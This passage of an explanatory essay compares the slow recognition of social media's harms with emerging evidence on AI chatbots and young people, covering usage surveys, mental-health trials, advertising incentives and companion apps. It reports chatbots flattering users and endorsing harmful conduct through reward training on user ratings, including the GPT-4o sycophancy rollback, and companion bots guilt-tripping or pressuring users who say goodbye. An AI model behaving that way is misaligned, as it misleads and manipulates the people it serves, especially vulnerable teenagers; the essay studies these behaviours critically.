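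The answers to these two questions can't show whether people are in a trap, because both questions are about changing one person's use while everyone else's stays the same. Rising user numbers can't show this either, and for years they were the most visible evidence about social media.

### Fifteen years from launch to law

The delay is easiest to measure for Instagram.

| Date | Event | Time since launch |
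|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | Instagram launches | |
| Early 2010s | Teenagers take up social media on smartphones | 1 to 4 years |
| Mid-2010s | Teenagers' mental health is visibly worse in several Western countries | about 5 years |
| 2017–2018 | Twenge publishes her Atlantic article and early papers linking the trend to screens | about 7 years |
| Autumn 2018 | Economists pay adults to leave Facebook | 8 years |
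| Autumn 2020 | Researchers pay adults to leave Instagram | 10 years |
| November 2024 | Australia passes the first national age limit of 16 | 14 years |
| 2025 | The results of the 2020 Instagram trial appear | more than 14 years |
| December 2025 | Australia's limit takes effect | 15 years |

A girl who was 11 when Instagram launched was 26 by the time Australia's age limit for social media took effect. About half of that 15-year delay came before the public alarm of 2017.

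Much of the delay in seeing the harms would have happened even if every company had been open and every politician quick. Suppose a harm takes two years to develop after a child joins a platform. A survey that runs every two years, like the CDC's, may need two more rounds to show that a rise is more than a blip. If a good study then takes another four years, ten years will have passed before anyone drafts a law.

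The last date in the table marks a political decision. There is still no large trial in children under 16, the age group the law covers.

### Research that runs behind

Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who studies technology and communities at Cornell University, think the delay sustains itself. Companies spend too little on safety research and leave the work to university scientists, who lack the money and data to produce good evidence of cause and effect in time. Without that evidence, governments struggle to regulate, and companies that face no regulation have little reason to pay for safety research.

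Their proposals, as the University of Cambridge summarises them, are meant to break this cycle. The public would report harms to a registry, much as people report polluted rivers. Researchers would test remedies while still gathering evidence of harm. Panels of experts or members of the public would decide how much evidence justifies starting these tests, and would require less when a company obstructs research.

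A registry would probably work well for sextortion, where victims know what happened to them, but it would work badly for depression. A girl who can't tell why she is unhappy can't report the cause, and reports would rise whenever the subject was in the news. The proposal to test remedies early is stronger, because an unnecessary trial of a night-time curfew would only deprive a few hundred families of some late evenings online.

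Scholars of technology described this problem long before social media. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, people have adjusted to it, and control has become "very difficult, expensive and slow" (quoted in Orben). He therefore advised governments to favour technologies that are easy to correct later.

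Social media fits only part of this description. More than 16 years after its launch, Facebook cut the weight it gave angry reactions when ranking posts to zero, and people used the site as much as before. Habits and expectations were much harder to change. In Australia, most children who had accounts before the age limit took effect still had them three months later.

### Radio, comics and other alarms

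The best argument against treating social media as a warning is that adults have raised similar alarms about many earlier forms of entertainment. Eighteenth-century writers worried about addiction to novels. In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. His work helped bring in restrictive laws, but teenagers remained aggressive, and critics later blamed video games.

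Orben describes a cycle with four stages. Parents and commentators become alarmed about a new technology. Politicians gain attention by sharing the alarm, and they ask scientists for answers. The scientists have to start over because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and the worry shifts to it. In 2020, she counted the fear that smartphones and social media cause depression as the latest round.

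*What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people are less inclined to believe a technology corrupts the young if they have experience of it themselves. This may help explain why adults keep raising alarms about new technologies, and it predicts regular false alarms from middle-aged people.

Arguments from precedent are also subject to a selection error, because people remember the warnings that were right, such as those about tobacco. Suppose ten new technologies reach children and two of them do serious harm. If adults panic about all ten, the chance that any one of them is harmful is still two in ten. If adults panic about the two harmful ones and four of the harmless ones, the chance that a technology they panic about is harmful rises to one in three. Nobody has a complete list of past panics, so nobody knows which figure is closer to the real one.

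But a list of radio, comics and novels is just as selective, because it includes only alarms that now sound silly. An alarm that faded wasn't necessarily false. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* points out that people once feared portable cameras as a threat to privacy and then got used to them, but they could still have lost some privacy. By Orben's own account, panics usually end when a newer technology distracts people, which can happen whether or not the old one was harmful.

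### Telling a justified alarm from a false one

If social media were a typical case of adults fearing what they didn't grow up with, the complaints should fade as users grow up. Instead, American teenagers became more likely to call social media bad for people their age, and the college students who used TikTok would pay, on average, for everyone on campus to quit. This evidence isn't decisive, because teenagers hear the same news as their parents, and Preston also thought that her young listeners dreaded the after-effects of the programmes they couldn't give up.

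Evidence is stronger when it could have come out the other way. The UK government's study sets out nine considerations that the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965 for judging whether a link is causal. They include whether the cause comes before the effect, whether more exposure brings more harm and whether experiments agree. The case that social media causes harm now does fairly well on experiments, at least for adults, but less well on exposure, where the studies conflict. Similarity to a known case is only one of Hill's nine considerations.

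Most of this evidence doesn't exist when somebody first raises an alarm. At that stage it is more useful to ask whether the alarm is about a specific harm, in specific people, that somebody could look for soon, and how much people would lose by taking a precaution if the alarm proved false. For example, researchers could soon test a claim that late notifications make 13-year-olds sleep an hour less, but a claim that a technology is ruining a generation is too vague to test. People would also lose little by turning notifications off at night, even if the claim about sleep were wrong.

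A warning can be justified and still turn out wrong. Kraut's team had followed real families before it warned about the internet in 1998, but most of the harm later disappeared. The pediatricians' 2011 warning about "Facebook depression" rested on poor evidence, yet Facebook had indeed made some students more depressed. Anyone who took that warning seriously could have started testing it on students immediately, because the health survey data eventually used to test it were already three years old.

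## What chatbots offer young people, and what keeps them using

By autumn 2025, about three years after ChatGPT's release, 64% of American teenagers had used a chatbot and about three in ten used one every day. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) draws these figures from the same Pew Research Center survey in which teenagers rated TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram. More than half had used a chatbot to look for information (57%) or get help with schoolwork (54%), and 47% had used one for fun. Far fewer had used one for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%).

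Chatbots have spread among young Americans about as fast as social media did, though people often say AI is spreading faster. Common Sense Media, an American group that studies and campaigns on children's technology, reports in its survey *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) that about 73% of online American teenagers used social networking sites by 2009, three years after Facebook opened to everyone over 13. AI looks faster when surveys count all its forms. In March 2026, 86% of American 9- to 17-year-olds had used some kind of AI, but the most common kind was the summary at the top of a page of search results, which people see without asking for it.

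Chatbots have reached younger children too. The most popular ones officially require users to be at least 13, yet nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, including more than a third of 9-year-olds, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). In Common Sense Media's March survey, the share was 58%, so the exact figure is uncertain.

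Young people's use of chatbots for emotional support is growing quickly. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A similar survey a year earlier found 13.1%. The new figure is about the same as the share who had received professional counselling. Of those who had asked a chatbot, 43% did so at least monthly, or about 8% of the age group.

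*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), the source of these figures, found that young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health had almost twice the odds of also asking a chatbot. Many therefore seem to use chatbots alongside professional help, though the survey can't show how many others ask a chatbot and never see a doctor.

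### Assistants, companions and the 72% figure

General assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer questions on any subject. Companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika offer a character with a name and personality. Teenagers mostly use general assistants. In the Pew survey, 59% of teenagers had used ChatGPT and 23% had used Gemini, the next most popular, according to Briefly's *Two-thirds of US teens use AI chatbots, says Pew*.

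In 2025, many news stories reported that 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions. The number came from a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 teenagers, which defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", as Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports. According to Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), the survey told teenagers that this could include ChatGPT or Claude if they used it as a companion, and gave chatting about their day as an example. The 72% could therefore include teenagers who had only once told ChatGPT about something like a football match.

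The result was so high that Michael Robb, the group's head of research, wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with tools like ChatGPT (Klein, 2025, *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*). Only about a third of those who had used companions, or about 24% of all teenagers, said they had done so for social interaction. Daily users made up 13%, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*.

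A broad definition is still useful for some purposes. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) count any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designers intended, because people can become attached to assistants too. But a survey that uses this definition should also ask how often people use the systems and for what, since "ever used" groups someone who joked with a chatbot once with someone who confides in one every night. The surveys' questions about personal use give very different answers.

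| Date and ages | What the question covered | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025, 13–17 | Getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| November 2025, 12–21 | Asking a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
| March 2026, 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | about 32% |
| April–May 2025, 13–17 | Ever using an AI companion, broadly defined | 72% |

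Age explains part of the gap between the first two rows, because people aged 18 to 21 use chatbots this way more than younger teenagers do. The third row may include people who don't think of their use as emotional support, such as a girl who asks how to reply to an annoying cousin. Some headline figures can't go in the table. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that four in five teenagers use chatbots for these purposes, but homework could largely account for that combined figure.

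### What users say they gain

Help with schoolwork is the most widely reported benefit. About half of all teenagers told Pew that chatbots had been at least somewhat helpful for it, and only 3% said they had been of little or no help. But students who copy a chatbot's answers may find it helpful and learn nothing. In the same survey, 59% said students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. Among children who used AI for homework every day, 28% told Common Sense Media that they struggled to start or finish homework without it. Children who find schoolwork hard also use AI more, so the struggle may have come first. Exams taken without a chatbot would measure learning better than asking students whether chatbots helped.

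Chatbots also answer questions that young people can't easily ask anyone else. Of the children who used AI, 57% had asked it about their health or body. A 13-year-old worried about a lump can get an explanation within seconds, including advice to see a doctor. The benefit depends on the answer being right, and many children may not check. Only 35% disagreed that AI can tell true things from false ones.

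Shy teenagers can rehearse conversations with a chatbot. Among children who used AI, 40% had practised conversations or social skills with it, and the share was higher among those who found it hard to make friends. A girl can try out five ways of apologising to a friend before she sends one. Researchers could easily test whether this helps by having a random half of a group of shy pupils practise for a month, then asking classmates who don't know who practised to rate a conversation with each pupil. One reason to doubt that it helps is that companions are built to be agreeable, while real conversations include disagreement and friction, as Robb pointed out to Klein.

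Privacy may be the benefit that matters most to unhappy teenagers. When asked why they used AI companions, 17% said the companions were always available, 14% said the companions didn't judge them, and 12% said they could share things they wouldn't tell friends or family. In RAND's survey, 63% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it. A boy who fears his father's reaction may ask for help only because he can do it secretly, but then nobody else will notice if the advice is bad.

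Adults describe similar benefits. Scientific American reports that subscribers to companion apps told a researcher they had joined after a loss or a period of isolation, or because they were introverted or autistic. Some found the companion a more satisfying friend than the people they had met.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from users' own accounts. In RAND's survey, 92% of those who took a chatbot's advice about their mental health called it somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers warn that this may reflect flattery rather than good advice. There is better evidence for narrower benefits. UC Davis' *Considering the Dangers as Artificial Intelligence Gets Smarter, More Rapidly Adopted* describes an experiment by the communication researcher Jingwen Zhang that measured people's steps instead of relying on whether they liked the chatbot. People whose chatbot used jokes and other persuasion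 to get them to exercise walked more than those who received basic reminders.

### How ratings reward agreement

Most young users could apparently stop using AI without much trouble. In March 2026, 20% of children who used AI said it would be somewhat or very hard to go a month without it, but 42% of daily users said so. Several things could make stopping hard for some people, beginning with how companies train the models.

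*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT. Its engineers start with a model that has learned to continue text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Next they give it a question, have it write several answers and score each one. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. As in engagement ranking, the score depends on how much weight each signal gets.

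Suppose a girl asks a chatbot whether she was right to ignore a friend's messages for a week. The chatbot could tell her she was right to protect her peace, or it could give a more balanced answer, that her friend may be hurt and she could send a message. In the invented scores below, the balanced answer scores higher on quality, but users prefer the agreeable one.

| | Quality | User rating | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
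|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Balanced answer | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The agreeable answer scores higher than the balanced one when user ratings count for more than 40% of the total. Over many thousands of such comparisons, the model would learn sycophancy, even if nobody at the company intended it. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with and flatter users, even when this makes answers less accurate or harms the users' interests.

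Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

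OpenAI's checks had missed the new version's sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the earlier version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

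A favourable first impression thus misled OpenAI, much as early surveys of Facebook users had missed any harm to their moods. The correction was far quicker, but this version flattered people so crudely that they noticed within days and complained. Users might never notice a model that sided with them only slightly too often.

Milder sycophancy was still widespread a year later. Researchers at Stanford University (2026) compared chatbots' responses to requests for personal advice with people's responses. On average, the models endorsed the user 49% more often than people did. For example, if people sided with the user in 40 of 100 quarrels, the models would do so in about 60. When the researchers described deceitful, illegal or otherwise harmful conduct, the models still endorsed it 47% of the time.

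The Stanford team also had more than 2,400 people talk to sycophantic and less sycophantic models. Participants preferred the sycophantic ones even when their advice was bad, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. This is the study's most worrying result, because a company that relies on users' preferences to decide between two versions will tend to pick the more flattering one.

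How current models compare depends on the test. Some tests check whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. GPT-4 often did this, while GPT-5 and other newer models rarely do. Other tests check whether a model takes the user's side in a personal dispute, and progress on these is less clear. The same model can rank at the top on one kind of test and at the bottom on the other.

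According to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic evaluated its own product with software it had chosen, so other companies' rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the pattern makes sense. Training can reward the right answer to an algebra question, but when a boy asks whether his girlfriend is treating him badly, the model has only his account, and nobody can easily score the reply.

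### Memory, persona and constant availability

A chatbot with memory can use what a person said in earlier conversations. A girl who mentioned her parents' divorce in March doesn't have to explain it again in May, which is convenient and may make her feel known. The saved history also gives her a reason not to switch to another service.

However, the evidence that memory itself creates attachment is weak. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 adults to discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned a third of the participants to a chatbot that kept summaries of earlier sessions, a third to one that had a profile of them based on a questionnaire, and the rest to one that had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, although the kind of personalisation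 somewhat affected what they disclosed about themselves.

The researchers work for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, and five days is a short time to form an attachment. The chatbot they tested was also unusually restrained, because they had instructed it not to heighten the emotion of a conversation after it sometimes did so in a pilot. Commercial companions may not have this instruction.

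A persona probably matters more. Companion apps give the chatbot a name, a history and apparent feelings, and some let users design these themselves. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials that varied how strongly chatbots sought a relationship with users, and Akbulut and colleagues report that this affected attachment. In the same research, memory made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, but did not make the chatbot more enjoyable.

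Users can come to feel responsible for a persona. Knox and colleagues describe people who felt guilty about deleting or neglecting their Replika, and one user who worried what would happen to his Replika if he could no longer talk to her. They also point out that a relationship with a chatbot has no natural end, whereas human relationships end when people move away, fall out or die. Assistants without an elaborate persona can also attract strong feelings. Thousands of users protested when OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o.

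Finally, chatbots reply within seconds at any hour. At two in the morning, a teenager's friends are asleep and a therapist's next appointment may be three weeks away. The teenager also doesn't have to listen to a chatbot in return, as she would with a friend. Immediate replies may help when she is distressed, but they may also remove the pause in which she would have calmed down, gone to sleep or decided to talk to her sister. Researchers could test this by randomly delaying replies at night and recording what users do instead.

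### When a user says goodbye

Some companion apps pressure people who try to leave. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes, 200 on each of six apps. A language model played the user and exchanged four messages with the companion before saying goodbye. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, such as trying to make the user feel guilty, hinting that the user would miss something, or refusing to let the user go. In Harvard University's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas said the number was much larger than the team had expected.

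The rate of manipulation was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.AI and 14% on Chai. The researchers found none on the sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for well-being, so companies can avoid it. The results don't show that the other companies planned it, because a model trained on human conversations may reproduce what clingy people write.

To see whether the pressure works, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six randomly chosen replies and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

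| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Role-played grab at the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

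Even the most effective manipulative reply kept people for less than a minute and a half longer than a polite reply did. News coverage often says that manipulation increased engagement up to 14-fold, but that multiple is large because engagement after the polite reply was very low. Most people who wrote back repeated that they were leaving. They stayed out of curiosity or anger, and many were also being polite, but enjoyment played no detectable part.

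These adults were 42 years old on average and had known the companion for 15 minutes. A lonely 14-year-old who has talked to the same character every night for months might find a plea much harder to ignore, but the experiment can't show that. In a separate experiment by the same team, people who encountered these tactics were more inclined to quit the app, complain about it to others and hold the company legally liable, according to the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026). Noticing the manipulation also weakened the effect of curiosity, so teaching teenagers to recognise these replies might help a little.

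Chatbots may also be becoming more intimate throughout the conversation. Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication at UC Davis, and five undergraduates audited 59 chatbots for expressions of intimacy, such as disclosing something about themselves or expressing emotion. They found that the rates of such expressions had been "skyrocketing", UC Davis reports. The university's account gives no figures, so it is unclear how large the increase was or whether a few companion apps caused most of it. Hilbert thinks companies make chatbots intimate to collect more data. But the audit examined what chatbots write, which doesn't show a company's motive. Training chatbots on user ratings could produce the same trend if users rate warmer answers higher.

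### What a longer conversation is worth

A company's reason to prolong a conversation depends partly on how it earns money. Every answer uses computing power, which costs the company something, while a subscriber pays the same fee however much she writes. A company's monthly profit from one user is roughly

fee + messages × (advertising income per message − cost per message)

The table uses a cost of one cent per message. The trade journalist Southern cites reports that advertisers initially paid $60 per thousand views in ChatGPT, or six cents a view. At that price, if users see an advertisement with every fifth message, the company earns 1.2 cents per message.

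| Profit in one month | 300 messages | 1,500 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber paying $20, no advertising | $17 | $5 |
| Free user, no advertising | −$3 | −$15 |
| Free user, with advertising | $0.60 | $3 |

On these figures, a company that relies on subscriptions loses money on long conversations and gains from them once it sells advertising. Subscriptions still give it a reason to make users feel that they can't do without the chatbot, even if it would prefer them to write less. A subscriber who writes 1,500 messages a month and stays for two years brings in $120, while one who writes 300 and cancels after two months brings in $34.

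Free users who see no advertising cost companies money in the short run, so companies limit their messages. These users are valuable mainly because some will later subscribe, and companies have a good opportunity to sell a subscription when the limit interrupts an absorbing conversation. Hilbert suspects that companies also use the conversations to improve their models.

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising a "last resort" (Total Retail, *OpenAI to Test Ads on ChatGPT*). The company began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. By August, it had also launched them in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Ads appear for adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. Free users can opt out, but then get fewer messages a day.

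OpenAI chooses advertisements using the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and how the user responded to earlier advertisements. It says that advertisers can't see conversations and that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers. The second promise addresses the danger that ChatGPT would recommend running shoes from whichever company paid the most, but it doesn't clearly cover how long conversations last. Even if no advertiser influences an answer, it can still end with a question that invites another message, which gives OpenAI another chance to show an advertisement. One way to check whether advertising lengthens conversations would be to compare how long they last on plans with and without it, before and after it began.

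Teenagers are partly outside this arrangement. OpenAI doesn't show advertisements to users who say they are under 18 or whom its software judges to be under 18, and it doesn't place advertisements near conversations about health or mental health. But a 15-year-old whom it mistakes for an adult will see advertisements in conversations about other subjects. If OpenAI ever adjusted its models to keep adults talking, teenagers who use the same models would probably talk longer too.

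## What is known about chatbots' effects on mental health

Trials of chatbots' effects on mental health have lasted from two weeks to a few months, and nearly all the participants were adults. The results also depend on what the researchers compared the chatbot with. For example, a girl who confides in a chatbot every evening might be worse off than if she had texted a friend, but better off than if she had lain awake worrying. Researchers would then correctly find harm if they compared chatbots with friends, and a benefit if they compared them with nothing.

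### Trials of general and companion chatbots

In the best-known trial, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had 981 adults, aged about 40 on average, use a chatbot for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more engaging one, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or about anything the person liked. The participants and the chatbot exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 a day per person.

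Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, report that these assignments had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. An earlier version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had reported some effects, so news stories from March 2025 may describe results that the revised version no longer supports. With about 327 people assigned to text and to each of the two voices, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more between them, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the 0.06 standard deviations that economists found for leaving Facebook.

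People usually quote the finding that participants who used the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how much people used it, so some may have used it more because they were already struggling. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, as *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out, so it can't show whether chatbots are better or worse than nothing.

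*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how a chatbot's warmth affects people. The researchers altered the internal calculations of one of Meta's language models to make five versions. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either their emotional lives or politics.

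| Effect after four weeks | Warm chatbot instead of cold | Emotional topics instead of politics |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | −0.06 SD |
| Reliance on the chatbot (0–100) | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Warmth had no clear effect on emotional health, a measure that combines depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimate is fairly precise, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.05 SD. Warmth also had no clear effect on loneliness and social connection, but it did make people more attached. They were sadder when conversations with a warm chatbot ended, by 6 points out of 100. People also rated the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, though the gap shrank from 11 points at the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

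Over the month, 23% of participants became sadder about parting from the chatbot while enjoying it less, which the researchers consider a sign of dependence. For every 23 people who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, about one more did for every 11 people. This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot's design can cause attachment. It is weaker evidence of anything like addiction, because people counted as showing the pattern even if each score changed only slightly.

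The people who discussed their feelings ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional group missed out on a benefit more than that it was directly harmed, because it did about as well as people in a separate study who had only one conversation, while the political group did better. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other, so this comparison is less reliable than those in the table.

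Two trials with students had more useful comparison groups. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a University of British Columbia experiment with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with a supportive chatbot and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. With about 100 students in each group, the trial could have missed a benefit smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. But it suggests that students who spend an evening with a chatbot instead of getting to know someone miss a chance to become less lonely.

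The other trial had a better result. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that students who used an AI well-being app became less lonely over a semester. Students without the app also became less lonely, presumably because they were making friends, but more slowly. Those with the app used it about three and a half days a week, more than the researchers had asked. The app was designed to improve well-being, so the result may not apply to a companion chatbot whose maker profits from keeping users talking.

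### Chatbots built for therapy

The evidence of benefit is strongest for chatbots designed to treat people who are already unwell. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. The trial randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, an anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder to either use Therabot for four weeks or stay on a waiting list. Symptoms of all three conditions fell more in the Therabot group.

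According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms fell by an average of 51% among depressed participants who used Therabot. That figure compares the same people before and after, and people on the waiting list improved too. After four weeks, depression scores on the 27-point PHQ-9 questionnaire had fallen by about 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list, so Therabot's estimated effect was 3.5 points. This is a large effect, but some of it may have come from participants knowing they were getting help.

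Staff also supervised the conversations. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. Teenagers who ask ChatGPT for help usually don't have this supervision.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT and no chatbot. The 147 participants were 20 to 74 years old and not in psychiatric treatment. Each participant in the two chatbot groups was meant to have nine conversations over three weeks. The table shows how each chatbot group differed from the group without one, in standard deviations.

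| | Therapy chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | −0.47 | −0.44 |
| Depression (a second questionnaire) | −0.25 | −0.12 |
| Anxiety | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Well-being | +0.12 | +0.20 |

Every difference favours the chatbots, but only those in the first row are statistically significant. The improvement was much smaller on the second depression questionnaire, which also measures how much depression interferes with daily life. Only 39% of the therapy group completed all their sessions. Many participants probably expected to benefit, since the researchers recruited partly through a well-being app from the same parent company as the therapy chatbot. Ordinary ChatGPT did about as well as the specialised product.

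*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pools trials of chatbots that teach people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts. In ten studies with 1,301 participants, these chatbots reduced depression by an average of 0.40 SD (plausible range 0.17 to 0.62). In eight studies of anxiety, the average benefit was 0.03 SD, which could easily have been due to chance.

There is less evidence about teenagers. Many older trials tested chatbots that pick from prepared replies, unlike ChatGPT, which composes new ones. Kuta and colleagues found that even a 2025 meta-analysis on young people included only three studies of chatbots that compose replies. In Japan, Fujita, Yano and colleagues tried to test a chatbot with young people waiting for psychiatric care, but ended the trial early (*Challenges in Implementing a Mobile AI Chatbot Intervention for Depression Among Youth*,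 2025).

### Why companion users are often lonely

Surveys can cover far more people and more years than trials, but lonely people are more likely to look for company, including from a chatbot. This makes companion chatbots look harmful in surveys even if they aren't.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and 80 of them start using a companion chatbot, as do 80 of the 800 who aren't lonely. Before the chatbot has had any effect, half of its users are lonely, compared with 14% of everyone else. If it then cures the loneliness of 20 users and harms nobody, a survey would still find 38% of users lonely, a far higher share than among non-users, even though the chatbot had only helped.

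The problem may be worse than it was for social media, because many people start using companion chatbots to feel less alone, while most teenagers join Instagram because their friends are there.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt less connected to others later used chatbots more for company. More social use of chatbots, in turn, predicted more loneliness on a single question about feeling isolated, but it didn't predict a fall in a broader and more stable measure of social connection. The researchers urge caution because they hadn't planned these analyses in detail beforehand.

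*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adults who used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily involved with the chatbot tended to spend less time with other people in person and to have lower well-being. The team included Robert Kraut, whose 1998 study first linked internet use to loneliness, and Jeff Hancock, who led the review of 226 social media studies.

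The differences were small. For each standard deviation of heavier use, people spent 0.17 SD less time with others, and for each standard deviation less time with others, their well-being was about 0.14 SD lower. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through lost company:

0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 SD

The rest of the link, which wasn't statistically significant by itself, was about 0.06 SD, for a total of roughly 0.08 SD.

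These results fit the theory that chatbots take up time people would have spent together. But the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same second survey, so they can't tell which changed first. How heavily people used Character.AI at the start didn't predict their later well-being once the researchers accounted for later use. More than 60% of the original participants didn't answer the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this, but the people who dropped out may have differed in ways the study didn't measure.

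Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that how much they used them didn't directly predict loneliness. Users' personalities, the size of their social networks and whether their use was causing problems were more informative.

### What teenagers report

The largest survey of teenagers suggests that few use chatbots in place of human help. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England had used chatbots for mental health support. Nearly all of these users also got help from friends, family or professionals, but around two-thirds still wanted more support. Pew found a much higher share among American teenagers, 12% of whom said they had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Wording may explain some of the gap, since a boy who asks ChatGPT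 how to get over a break-up may not call it mental health support.

A smaller group of children may prefer chatbots to others their own age. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one American state. In a typical classroom, two to four said they would rather interact with an AI than with someone their own age, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). Chatbots may be drawing these children away from their classmates, or the children may already have found their classmates hard to talk to.

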